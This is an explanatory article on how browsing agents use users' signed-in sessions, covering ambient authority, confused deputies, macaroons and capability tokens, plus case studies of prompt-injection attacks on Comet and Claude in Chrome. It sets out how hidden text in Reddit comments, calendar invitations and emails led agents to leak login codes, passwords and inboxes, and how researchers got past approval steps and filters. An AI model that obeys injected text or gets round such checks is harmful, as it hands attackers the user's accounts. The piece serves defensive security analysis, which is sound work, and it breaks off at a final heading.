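# Browsing agents: using the owner's logged-in sessions or limited credentials of their own

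## How websites recognise a signed-in user, and what changes when an agent does the clicking

A browsing agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a user by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta all offer one, and anyone can build their own from open-source kits. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) describes how these systems work in a loop. Software converts the current page into input for the model, the model returns one or more actions, such as opening an address, clicking or typing, and the software carries them out in the browser and starts again.

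Most tasks worth giving to an agent require a login, so the agent needs proof that it may act for the user. It can work inside the user's own browser, where the user is already signed in, or it can hold a credential of its own that allows only some of what the user can do. The choice matters because of what a website checks after login.

### What happens at login

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, has almost no memory: by default a server treats each request as if it had never met the sender. Cookies fix this, and Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, set out the rules for them. A typical login goes like this:

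1. The user submits a password, and perhaps a one-time code.
2. The server checks them and opens a record for this visit, filed under a long random identifier.
3. The server sends the identifier to the browser with an instruction to store it. Barth's sample value is 31d4d96e407aad42.
4. The browser adds that value to each later request to the site.
5. The server looks up the record under the identifier and treats the request as the user's.

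The value in step 4 is the session cookie, which the browser sends automatically with each request to a site so that the site can recognise a signed-in user. The site no longer needs the password. The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, require that a session continue based on possession of a secret the server issued at login.

A server can limit a cookie to certain hosts, to encrypted connections or to a period of time, and can hide it from scripts on the page. None of these restrictions concerns which person or program is operating the browser. A cookie can also last a long time. Barth gives two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a session identifier, while *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the revised text of the same standard, recommends an upper limit of 400 days for cookies in general.

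When an agent presses "Pay" in a browser where the user is signed in, the browser sends the same request, with the same cookie, as it would if the user had clicked. With nothing forged to detect, the server matches the cookie to an open session and makes the payment.

A site often can't recognise an agent by its network address or browser name, because many agents run in ordinary Chrome-type browsers on the user's home connection. Behaviour was a better clue in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). The researchers built a test website, ran seven browsing agents through flight booking, shopping and forum tasks a thousand times each, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Some agents pasted text where people type it, or jumped the pointer straight to a button with no movement in between. A classifier trained on such habits detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare,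 a large web-infrastructure company, detected one. The researchers concede that later agents may behave more like people. Even a perfect detector would not show the account holder whether an agent was doing what its user asked or what a stranger asked, since it may type the same way in both cases.

Tying a session to one device doesn't close the gap either. Chrome on Windows now supports such sessions. According to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, the browser creates a secret key in the computer's security chip, and the site can ask for proof that the session is still on that machine. The feature is on by default for Google's business customers, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). It defends well against a thief who copies the cookie to another computer, but an agent inside the user's own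 browser passes the check because it is already on the right computer.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A session cookie gives a browser what security engineers call ambient authority, which is power that applies to any request a program makes because of who it runs as, without the program presenting a specific permission. A signed-in browser has this authority on every site where the user has logged in. It can delete a message just by sending the request, without showing that anyone approved that particular deletion.

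The classic account of this problem is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler (a program that translates source code into something a machine can run) permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy thought that making the compiler refuse that name would not have been much of a fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. The compiler ran with both its own permissions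 and its user's, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program that one party leads into misusing authority it received from another. Cross-site request forgery is the web's version of this problem. A hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to the visitor's bank, for example, and the browser attaches the bank's cookie even though the hostile page chose the request.

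Barth traces the weakness to the way the address in a web request identifies what to act on while the cookie authorises the action, since the two can come from different people. The usual remedy in theory is a capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way, but the web still uses cookies. The revised standard, which the Internet Engineering Steering Group approved in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025), repeats Barth's warning about ambient authority nearly word for word.

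Sites have defences against forged requests. A site can mark its cookie so that the browser withholds it when another site starts the request. It can also put a secret value in its forms and reject any submission without it. Both defences separate requests that begin on the site's own pages from requests that begin elsewhere. A browsing agent opens the site's real page and fills in its real form, so its request carries the cookie and the secret value and passes both checks.

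### Text that an agent mistakes for instructions

In Hardy's story the outsider could only supply a file name. A browsing agent reads whole pages, and its model can't reliably tell the user's request from the other text it reads. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which is text in a page, message or file that an AI agent reads and mistakes for instructions. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or cookie, because a product review, shared document or email is enough if the agent reads it.

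Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) analyse one such attack on Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, in *ceLLMate*. A user asked the agent to look into a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project was public, so anybody could file a report, and this one contained text that led the agent to open the user's Hacker News account, copy the private email address there and send it to a domain the attacker controlled. The agent could see the address because the user was logged in to Hacker News, but it was following text written by a stranger. Hardy's compiler was misused in the same way, though an agent can be led through a whole sequence of actions.

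Browsers normally prevent this sort of traffic between sites through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. Hossen points out that an agent bypasses this barrier in its ordinary work, because it reads a page on one site and then acts on another. Banning this would also rule out most of the errands people want an agent to do.

### The March electricity bill

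Suppose a user who is signed in to a webmail service and a bank asks an agent to find the March electricity bill in their mailbox and pay it if it is under 80 dollars. Even this modest errand requires the agent to access private data, make a payment and read messages that other people wrote.

The exact powers vary by mail service and bank, but the mismatch looks roughly like this:

| | What the live sessions allow | What the bill needs |
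|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Every message and attachment, including password-reset links and login codes from other sites | The March message from the electricity company |
| Writing and changing mail | Sending as the user, deleting messages, forwarding future mail to an outside address | Nothing |
| Reading bank data | Balances, statements and past payments for every account under the login | At most, whether one account can cover the bill |
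| Moving money | Payments to any payee, up to the bank's own limits | One payment to the electricity company, for the billed amount, under 80 dollars |
| Settings | New payees, a new phone number or postal address | Nothing |
| Time | Until the sessions end, perhaps weeks | A few minutes |

The middle column is the agent's blast radius, or everything an attacker could do after taking control of the agent. The right-hand column is close to the task envelope, which is the set of specific actions that the user's request authorises, fixed before the agent starts.

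Two things make the gap worse than the table suggests. Banks often ask for a fresh code before an unusual payment, which would shorten the middle column, but some services send their codes by email and this agent is reading the email. Hossen cites a disclosed case in which an agent asked to summarise a public page read a one-time password from the user's signed-in mailbox and posted it where the attacker could collect it. The right-hand column is also hard to pin down, because the user said "the electricity bill" without giving a payee or account number. The agent will take those from a message, and anyone who knows the user's address can send a message that looks like a bill. A limit of 80 dollars caps the loss from a fake bill, but it doesn't ensure that the money reaches the electricity company. That requires something outside the mailbox to identify the company, such as the bank's list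 of payees the user has paid before.

### Four arrangements

An access token is a credential that a service issues to a program so that the program can call the service for a user, usually with limits and an expiry time. Its scope defines which actions or data it covers. A mail service, for example, might offer one scope for reading messages and another for sending them. Most access tokens are issued through OAuth, the standard procedure by which an account holder approves a program's access. A session cookie has no scope and generally allows anything the user can do on the site.

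With that in hand, there are four ways to equip an agent for the electricity bill.

Some agents work in the user's browser and use the cookies already there. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes agents that run as browser extensions with direct access to open tabs and active sessions. This requires no setup, and neither the mail service nor the bank has to cooperate or even know. It also exposes everything in the middle column of the table, plus every other site where the user is signed in. Others start in a clean browser with no cookies, on the user's machine or a remote one. That protects the other sites, but once the user signs in to the mailbox and the bank there, the agent has full access to both accounts' sessions.

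An agent can act through the user's live session while a filter outside the model checks what it does. Meng and colleagues argue that the filter should check the requests the browser sends rather than the clicks, because the same click can read a message or delete it depending on what is under the pointer. If the task is to find a bill in the user's email and pay it, the filter might allow requests that read mail and a single payment request under 80 dollars. Someone has to work out which request makes the payment and which field holds the amount. The site itself could set a cruder limit by issuing one cookie for reading and another for writing, which Bingler and colleagues suggest for an unrelated problem with links between sites. An agent with only the reading cookie could find the bill but not pay it.

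The mail service and the bank each issue the agent an access token, and the agent never handles the user's cookies. Each service enforces the token's limits itself, so a hijacked agent can get only what the scope covers. How well this protects the user depends on whether the service offers a scope close to what the errand requires. Permission to read mail commonly covers the whole mailbox, even when the agent needs only one bill from March.

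An agent with a separate account signs in under its own name. The user forwards a bill to the agent's address, or shares one folder, and the agent pays from an account where the user keeps perhaps 100 dollars. The bank's records then show which payments the agent made, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets the forwarded mail and the 100 dollars. But the user has to do the forwarding, which is a fair part of the work the agent was supposed to save, and the bank has to be willing to open an account that a program will operate.

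## The capability argument against ambient authority, with macaroons as an example

The case for giving an agent less than the user's whole session is older than browsing agents. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) compared two ways of recording who may do what on a computer and argued that one of them makes confused deputies very hard to avoid.

### Access lists and capabilities

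A table can represent access rights, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, account or other protected resource. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that resource. A system can store the table by column, giving each file a list of who may open it (an access control list), or by row, giving each program its own set of capabilities. The cells are the same either way, so many engineers assumed the two designs were interchangeable.

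Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how a program refers to the thing it wants. With an access list, the program supplies a name, such as a file path, and the system checks whether the program's user is on the list for that file. The name is separate from the permission, and a program can use a name it got from anyone. With capabilities, the program presents one token that both identifies the file and grants permission to use it. They compare ambient authority to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone allowed through, so a person uses a permission without selecting it.

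The two designs also differ in which users and programs they can distinguish. An access list is practical to maintain only if the names on it change slowly, so its entries usually stand for people, and every program a person starts gets all of that person's permissions. A bank, for example, has an entry for the account holder but not for the agent the account holder started to pay one bill. To give such agents their own entries, the bank would have to add and delete one for every errand.

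A session cookie is a token, as a capability is, but it only identifies the user making the request. A website that relies on cookies therefore works like an access list.

### The argument in steps

Miller and colleagues were writing about programs in general. For a browsing agent the argument runs like this:

1. To do anything on a website, an agent has to name a target, such as a payee, a message or an address to send to.
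2. The agent takes many of these names from text that other people wrote, so an attacker who gets text in front of the agent can influence which target it names.
3. Under ambient authority, naming a target is enough to act on it, because the browser supplies the user's permission with every request.
4. An attacker who influences the names therefore steers the user's permission.
5. If the agent had to present a token for the specific target, naming a target for which it held no token would achieve nothing.
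6. So the name and the permission should travel together.

Attackers can influence the choices of some models much more than others. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested 27 models on injected text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper ones in 60%. One flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never attempted it. The argument against ambient authority still holds if only some models fail, because an attacker can put the same text in front of many agents and wait for one to act on it.

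Mellafe Zuvic also looked at whether naming is enough to act in three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent gets. None of them, by default, checks the values that the model fills in. He fed LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried out the change on a mock payment system. Taking tools away from an agent helps, but not much if the remaining tool accepts any account number. (His title uses "capability" for the mere presence of a tool. A capability in the sense of Miller and colleagues would have named the account.)

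The remedy is to make a program choose which permission it is using, and to let it name only the things it holds permission for. If the compiler in Hardy's story had worked this way, the user would have had to give it a token for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, as Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread*. In a later exchange, which Frantz (2015) quotes in his reply on another list, Jerry Leichter called it a nice piece of work that "cheats a bit", because it answers complaints about what capabilities can't do by pointing to extensions of the model. His complaint doesn't affect the point about names, but it does apply to revocation. Nobody can take back a bare capability once they have handed it out, so Miller and colleagues propose that the owner hand out a go-between instead, which passes requests along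 until the owner switches it off. This works, and the technique dates from the 1970s, but somebody has to build and run the extra machinery.

### Macaroons

In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues tried to bring some of this to ordinary web servers. In their conference slides, they complain that cookies are easy to steal, carry broad authority and lack flexibility. A macaroon is a cookie-like credential with a list of conditions, called caveats, and the service honours it only if every caveat holds. Anyone who has a macaroon can add a caveat without contacting the service, but someone who has only the narrowed version can't remove it.

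The trick is a chain of keyed hashes. HMAC is a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string. Without the key, nobody can work out the right string for a new message, and the strings don't reveal the key that made them. A macaroon begins with an identifier, which tells the service which secret key it used, and every caveat adds a link:

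```
sig(0) = HMAC(key, id)
sig(n) = HMAC(sig(n-1), caveat n)
```

Each signature becomes the key for the next one, and the macaroon carries only the last signature in the chain.

Now suppose that a bank issued macaroons, and that the user kept one in a wallet app on their phone. It permits any payment from their current account and consists of an identifier and sig(0). The user wants an agent to pay the March electricity bill if it is under 80 dollars, so the wallet adds three caveats:

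```
sig(1) = HMAC(sig(0), "payee = electricity company")
sig(2) = HMAC(sig(1), "amount < 80")
sig(3) = HMAC(sig(2), "time < 3 April, 18:00")
```

The wallet gives the agent the identifier, the three caveats in plain text and sig(3). It keeps the earlier signatures, and the bank's key has never left the bank. When the agent asks for a payment, it sends all of this with the request. The bank uses the identifier to look up the key, recomputes the chain of signatures and compares the result with sig(3). If they match, the bank checks the request's payee and amount against the caveats, and the deadline against its own clock.

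An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's own payment checker refused amounts above a ceiling, but it let through an amount that was not a number, because "not a number" isn't greater than anything. The bank can avoid this mistake by requiring the caveat to be true before the payment goes ahead.

Suppose injected text persuades the agent to delete the second caveat, the 80-dollar limit, and send the other two. The bank will compute sig(0) and sig(1) as before and then HMAC(sig(1), "time < 3 April, 18:00"), and the agent has to supply that last value. It can't, because it would need sig(1) and has only sig(3). Getting sig(1) from sig(3) would mean recovering an HMAC key from the output. Deleting the last caveat fails for the same reason, since the agent would have to present sig(2), the key that produced sig(3). Changing 80 to 8,000 also fails, because the bank would compute a different sig(2) and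 therefore a different sig(3) from the one the agent has.

The agent can add a caveat such as "amount < 8000" and compute a valid new signature, but it gains nothing because the original limit must still hold. If it adds a caveat naming a different payee, no payment can satisfy both payee caveats, and the macaroon becomes useless.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal security definitions for macaroons, and Birgisson and colleagues credit López-Alt with complete proofs for three versions of the design. The proofs assume that the earlier signatures stay secret. If the wallet and the agent ran in the same program and the agent could read sig(0) from memory, the agent could start from the unrestricted macaroon and leave out everything the wallet had added.

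The payee caveat matters most, because without it the agent could again pay anyone it named. Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons credentials rather than capabilities, because holding one is necessary but not sufficient. The caveats must also hold, and the service can run further checks of its own. A macaroon is text, so a hijacked agent could send a copy to a stranger, but here the stranger could only use it to pay the user's electricity bill. Where a copy could do real harm, a caveat can tie the macaroon to one network address or one device.

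The bank can't check every condition itself. For example, it doesn't know what the electricity company charged for March. Birgisson and colleagues invented the third-party caveat, which requires a proof from somebody else. The wallet would make up a fresh key and put two encrypted copies of it into the macaroon, one that the electricity company can open and one that the bank can open. The agent takes the company's copy to the company, which looks up the bill and returns a second, short-lived macaroon signed with the fresh key. The company can add its own caveat, such as "amount = 64.20". The bank checks both macaroons together and needs no arrangement with the electricity company. A fake bill in the mailbox would then have no effect on the amount, but the electricity company would have to run such a service.

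Birgisson and colleagues suggest that sites could make their login cookies into macaroons, so that a browser could narrow the user's cookie before an agent touched it. The usual difficulty is that the site would have to issue cookies in this form and evaluate caveats about payees or folders, and the browser and the site would have to agree on how to write those caveats. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because anyone with the key that verifies a macaroon could also rewrite it. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard first in a slide on why not to use macaroons.

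### When nobody knows the right grant in advance

To write the caveats for the electricity bill, the user had to know the payee, the maximum amount and the deadline. A user who asks for a cheap weekend in Lisbon doesn't know which airline or hotel the agent will pay, or how many sites will require a login. If users have to get the grant right before the agent starts, they will make it broad so that the task doesn't fail, and a broad grant loses most of the security advantage that capabilities have over ambient authority.

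Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, show that a small mistake in the initial grant can have large effects. They built a checker that stands between agents and their tools and enforces whatever the grant allows. Keeping the checker fixed, they varied the grant and replayed 45 scripted attacks and 45 legitimate tasks. With the narrowest workable grant, the checker stopped every attack and no legitimate task. When the grant included one extra web address, which a developer might add for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks got through, and the checker stopped only those that tried to use a permission after the user had cancelled it. When the grant omitted the permission to send off the result, the checker blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. The exact counts depend on which attacks they chose to script, but both kinds of mistake look easy to make.

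The best reply is that the agent can be granted permissions as it needs them. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses software that the model doesn't control to issue a token for each action when the agent proposes it. In its sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent can get it only after obtaining a token to check the balance. Issuing tokens this often takes little time. Birgisson and colleagues created a macaroon in 16 microseconds in one programming language, and in their demonstration an online image editor needed about 5 milliseconds to obtain a credential for a single picture.

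Macaroons also let a grant become narrower as the agent learns more. The wallet can start with "under 80 dollars, to the electricity company" and add the exact amount once the agent has found the bill. The agent can also safely add this caveat itself, since adding a caveat never widens the grant. If the bill turns out to be 92 dollars, the agent has to go back to the user, as the user intended.

Someone still has to write the rule for issuing tokens, and that rule can't come from the agent. Mellafe Zuvic points out that letting the model set its own limits is circular, because the text that corrupted the action can corrupt the limits too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept that their system can't make up for a policy that allows too much. Policies can also allow too little by accident. Their analysis tool found a permission in their banking policy that no agent could obtain, because its conditions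 conflicted. The objection has very little force for paying a known company's bills, where the rule is easy to write. It has real force for errands like the weekend in Lisbon, where the rule might be a budget and a list of travel sites, which leaves the agent a lot of room.

### When the agent misuses what it was given

An agent can misuse a token even when the token grants exactly the right authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an agent with legitimate authority that injected text turns towards an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Similarly, the compiler in Miller and colleagues' retelling was authorized to write to the billing file but did so for the wrong purpose. They claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies, not that it guarantees a deputy will never be confused.

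Suppose an agent holding the electricity macaroon has been hijacked. It could decline to pay, or pay 79.99 on a bill of 64.20. It could also pay 79.99 repeatedly until 18:00, because none of the three caveats limits the number of payments. To stop that, the bank would have to record that it had already honoured the macaroon's identifier. AgentCap does something similar by tracking how many uses each token has left. But all the money would go to the electricity company, so the attacker would get nothing, and the user would have to phone the company about a large credit. With the live bank session, the same agent could have added a new payee and sent the money there. The narrow token doesn't keep the agent on task, but it limits the damage to a tolerable level.

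This reply is much weaker when the permitted action sends text to a place where outsiders can read it. Suppose a checker looks at who is acting, for what purpose, on which kind of data, by which operation and to which destination, but ignores the content and size of the message. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if such a checker lets an agent post to a destination outsiders can see, there is always a way to leak a secret there. The proof replaces the words of a harmless, allowed message with the secret. The checker still allows the message because nothing it looks at has changed.

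Their tests came out the same way. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data when nothing restrained the agent, and 9 leaked with the checker in place. All nine were code reviews, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. They also tried a filter that blocked any outgoing message containing the secret. Nothing leaked, but the filter also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved giving the same information to the user or adding it to an internal record. They recommend using both checks, but applying the content filter only to destinations that outsiders can see.

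AgentCap allows a blunter policy, which forbids an agent from holding certain tokens in the same session, such as a token that reads private data and another that sends messages outside. This stops the agent from leaking the mailbox by email, but it also blocks many useful errands, such as looking up a date in the mailbox and sending it to the landlord.

### When the agent holds many tokens

An agent that has worked for the same user for a few months might have tokens for the electricity company, the landlord, the mailbox, a shared drive and several shops. If its software automatically attaches whichever token fits the page the agent has just opened, the agent is back to using ambient authority, because it names a target without choosing which permission to use. Miller and colleagues described this problem in 2003, comparing tokens to keys on a ring. They warned that a program that tries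 every key in a lock until one turns risks becoming a confused deputy, even though it can tell the keys apart.

Making the model choose the token deliberately doesn't solve the problem, because a page can influence that choice too. For example, someone could write in a comment on a recipe site that the tax folder needs to be shared with a new accountant, and an agent that has a token for sharing folders might use it.

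Miller and colleagues advise labelling each key with its purpose on receipt and using it for nothing else. In an ordinary program, the programmer's code can keep the labels. In a browsing agent, labels in the model's input are only text, which injected text can contradict, so software outside the model has to hold them. AgentCap ties every token to one session and one declared purpose, but the model declares the purpose, so a hijacked agent can always claim to be paying a bill. The more useful check is on where a value came from. The software records where the agent has seen each payee and refuses a payment if the payee appeared only in untrusted text, but allows it if the user also named the payee in the request.

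This rule makes errands like paying a new plumber harder, because the plumber's account number usually arrives only by email. The first payment would have to wait until the user confirmed the number. That delay seems reasonable, given how many frauds consist of an email with a new account number.

Mellafe Zuvic's checker uses a fixed list of approved accounts that the model can neither see nor change. He let another model attack it for 40 rounds, telling the attacker each time why its last attempt had failed. The attacker made 29 unauthorised attempts, and none succeeded. However, the list held only one account, and a household would need more.

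A simpler precaution is for the user to start a fresh agent for each errand and give it only the tokens for that errand. If injected text misleads the agent, the agent can then misuse only the permissions that the errand needed anyway.

Macaroons limit an agent only if it has no other way to get the same access. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, each of three coding agents could bring about in its various modes. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the agent's file-editing tool, but the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode because it could still run shell commands that edit files. Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell in its planning mode, and the number fell from 552 to 76. A browsing agent can also have a second route. If it has a macaroon for one electricity payment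 but works in a browser where the user is signed in to the bank, it can still make other payments, because the bank's payment page will accept the user's session cookie.

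## Comet and Claude in Chrome: agents inside the user's signed-in browser

Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a complete browser with an assistant in its sidebar. Claude in Chrome, from Anthropic, is an extension for Google's Chrome browser. Both agents reach the user's accounts through the user's own open sessions, so neither needs a token from any website.

### How the agents get the sessions

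Comet's assistant works in the same browser where the user signs in to their mail and their bank. According to *PerplexedBrowser*, the security company Zenity Labs' report on one attack, a single login lets the assistant operate entirely under the user's identity from then on. Comet also has a connector for Gmail and calendars, which TechSpot describes as opt-in and revocable. Revoking it doesn't sign the browser out of Gmail, though, so the assistant could still open the mailbox as a web page.

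Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions that the user grants when installing the extension. The most important here is "debugger", which lets the extension click, type and take screenshots. Others let it read the text of pages and open or switch tabs. Because the extension operates Chrome itself, Chrome adds the user's cookies to the resulting requests.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* shows the reason for this design. Many tools, such as internal dashboards, old business systems and suppliers' portals, don't connect to Claude, but the extension can reach them "using your existing logins". A small electricity company may never build an interface for other people's software, but it probably has a page where customers sign in. An agent in the signed-in browser can use that page today, along with every other site where the user has an account.

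*Mind the Web* shows that an extension agent inherits the user's site permissions as well as their logged-in sessions. If a user has allowed Google Meet to use the camera and microphone, injected text could lead the agent to join a meeting with both switched on. A clean browser on the user's machine starts without such permissions, but an agent in it can still reach local files. An agent in a remote browser can't, although some remote agents, including OpenAI's Operator, could keep logins that the user had entered. In 2025 the researchers attacked four agents of these different kinds, with success rates between 80% and 100%. A clean browser evidently didn't make the models harder to fool, but it limited what a fooled model could misuse. Comet is a browser rather than an extension, but its agent inherits the user's permissions and sessions as extension agents do.

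### What the user can restrict

Claude in Chrome has three modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets out:

- **Manually approve.** Claude asks before each action. In the older version of the side panel, the user instead approves a plan that names the sites Claude will use.
- **Automatically approve.** A classifier, which is a separate automatic check, reviews each action and blocks those that look unsafe. This is the default in the newer side panel.
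- **Skip all approvals.** Claude doesn't ask, and nothing checks its actions.

A user can also give Claude lasting permission for one site, and a company can limit it to a list of approved sites. In every mode, Claude is supposed to ask before entering sensitive information. Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting messages, so it could find the March electricity bill but shouldn't pay it. Anthropic also prohibits "Completing instructions from emails or web content", which is what injected text gets a model to do, but this ban works only if the model or a classifier recognises the instruction.

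Comet's controls are similar. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes settings that let users choose when the assistant may act and that require their permission before it logs in or completes a purchase. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* reports that Perplexity later gathered the controls into one panel, where users can block tasks on particular sites or switch off the assistant's web actions. Companies can do the same for their staff or require consent case by case, according to Perplexity's help pages.

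These settings control where the agent may go and when it must stop and ask, but they don't reduce the access that the signed-in session has on a site the user allows.

### What researchers got the agents to do

Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques the firm found that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

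On 20 August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building an agent for it, published an attack of its own. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, collected a one-time login code from their signed-in Gmail and posted both in a public reply. That was enough to take over the Perplexity account. (The case that Hossen cites appears to be this one.)

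Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix, which Brave found incomplete a day later. By 13 August the attack seemed to have stopped working, but after publication Brave discovered that it had not been fully fixed and reported it again. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib question whether a browser needs the power to read every logged-in site to summarise a Reddit discussion. It doesn't, and they recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing.

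Zenity Labs used Comet to steal credentials from the password manager 1Password. Perplexity had announced a partnership with 1Password in September 2025, and Zenity Labs noticed that 1Password's extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the user's vault automatically. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden far down in its description. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, the assistant opened the vault and sent a stored username and password to Zenity's server. In a second version, it changed the account password and sent out the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires on every new device. The Secret Key protects against an outsider who has stolen a password, but it didn't help here because the agent was already inside the user's session. Zenity Labs note that two-factor login would have prevented the full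 takeover, though not the theft of individual passwords.

Zenity reported this to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password decided its product had no vulnerability, but added optional settings that make the attack harder. Perplexity improved its detection of injected text, asked users for confirmation more often and let them block the assistant from chosen sites. Zenity Labs considers site blocking the strongest of these controls because it works regardless of what the model has read, and thinks it would have prevented the entire attack. But users had to add each site by hand, and blocking was off by default when Zenity Labs announced the findings in March 2026.

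On 26 December 2025 the security firm Koi told Anthropic about a flaw in the Claude in Chrome extension that could have let any website take control of it. Anthropic confirmed the flaw the next day and released a fix on 15 January, which made the extension check exactly which site a message had come from. Arkose Labs, whose page the attack had also used, fixed the page in February.

On 27 December Zenity reported that a single email could make the agent act against its user. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that began when the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails. Instructions hidden in one email led Claude to run the attacker's code in the browser, using its tool for running scripts on open pages. The code copied the inbox to Zenity's server. It also collected login codes from Gmail as they arrived, which let Zenity take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts.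 In another version, after the user approved a plan that included Google Drive, the attack shared every file in the user's Drive with an outside account, which would keep its access even if the user changed their password. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" a month later and ruled a follow-up ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs said the risks remained at the time of publication.

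ClaudeBleed, which LayerX reported on 27 April 2026, let another extension in the same browser send commands to Claude in Chrome. Claude in Chrome accepted commands from any script running on Anthropic's site, claude.ai, without checking who had put the script there. Another extension could put one there without asking Chrome for any permissions. LayerX used this to share a private Drive file with an outsider and to copy source code from a private GitHub project. They also had Claude summarise the last five emails, send the summary to a stranger and delete the sent message. Claude in Chrome's requests for approval didn't stop them, because it didn't tie an approval to a particular action and LayerX could supply the approval themselves.

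Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and had a fix ready. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, added approval steps but left the channel open, and LayerX found it could skip those steps by starting the agent in a different mode. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July another firm, Manifold Security, found the gap still open in version 1.0.80. By then Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, but these included tasks on the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google Doc. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) adds that Anthropic had closed both of Manifold's reports as resolved, and that its patch restricted the requests without restricting who could make them. The Hacker News noted that the user still had to click an approval box in what was then the default mode. In the newer side panel, where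 approval is automatic by default, that protection depends on the classifier.

Zenity presented its widest set of attacks, called PleaseFix, at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the targets as Claude in Chrome, Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Edge. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* groups the attacks into six families. In one, an attacker planted false entries in the browser's history, and Gemini later treated them as facts about the user and deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account. In another, Comet gave the attacker control of the whole computer through AI tools running on it.

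Zenity reported the attacks to all five vendors. Perplexity blocked the assistant from opening local files, but Zenity got past the block twice by writing the file addresses differently. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report in January 2026, but SecurityWeek saw no easy patch, because the attack relies on the product's intended behavior. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming people about them. It also published no success rates, so its findings are evidence that the attacks can work, but not of how often they do.

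### Which of these a patch can end

Koi's finding and ClaudeBleed are both flaws in the product's code, and they would exist even if the model never mistook a web page for an instruction. In each case the extension accepted commands from the wrong sender, and a proper check on senders would fix the problem without any loss to the user. LayerX recommends such a check, along with one-time tokens that tie each approval to a specific action, which the extension doesn't currently do. The tokens would apply the capability remedy inside the extension itself.

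The attacks by Reddit comment, calendar invitation and email are harder to fix, because the sessions were genuine and every site was right to accept them. In *PleaseFix*, a talk abstract, Zenity's co-founder Bargury (2026) calls the product features behind such attacks "design choices, not vulnerabilities". That goes a little far, since Anthropic could have restricted the script tool that made the email attack so damaging. But Brave's attack needed only the ability to read pages, open addresses and post a reply, and an agent without those abilities wouldn't be much use.

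The user's sessions matter in the first group as well. ClaudeBleed let a rogue extension give the agent orders, and the extension could reach private mail and code only because the user was signed in. In a browser with no logins, the same flaw would have given the extension an agent that could read public pages.

The agent's ambient authority in these cases extends beyond the owner's logins. Many programs on a personal computer accept any request from the same computer, on the assumption that the owner made it. Zenity used such programs to get from Comet to the whole machine. A browser without the owner's logins could still contact them if it ran on the same computer, so protection requires running the browser elsewhere or blocking local addresses. Zenity found that Gemini in Chrome and Edge both try to block these addresses, but it got around both blocks.

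### Models that are harder to hijack

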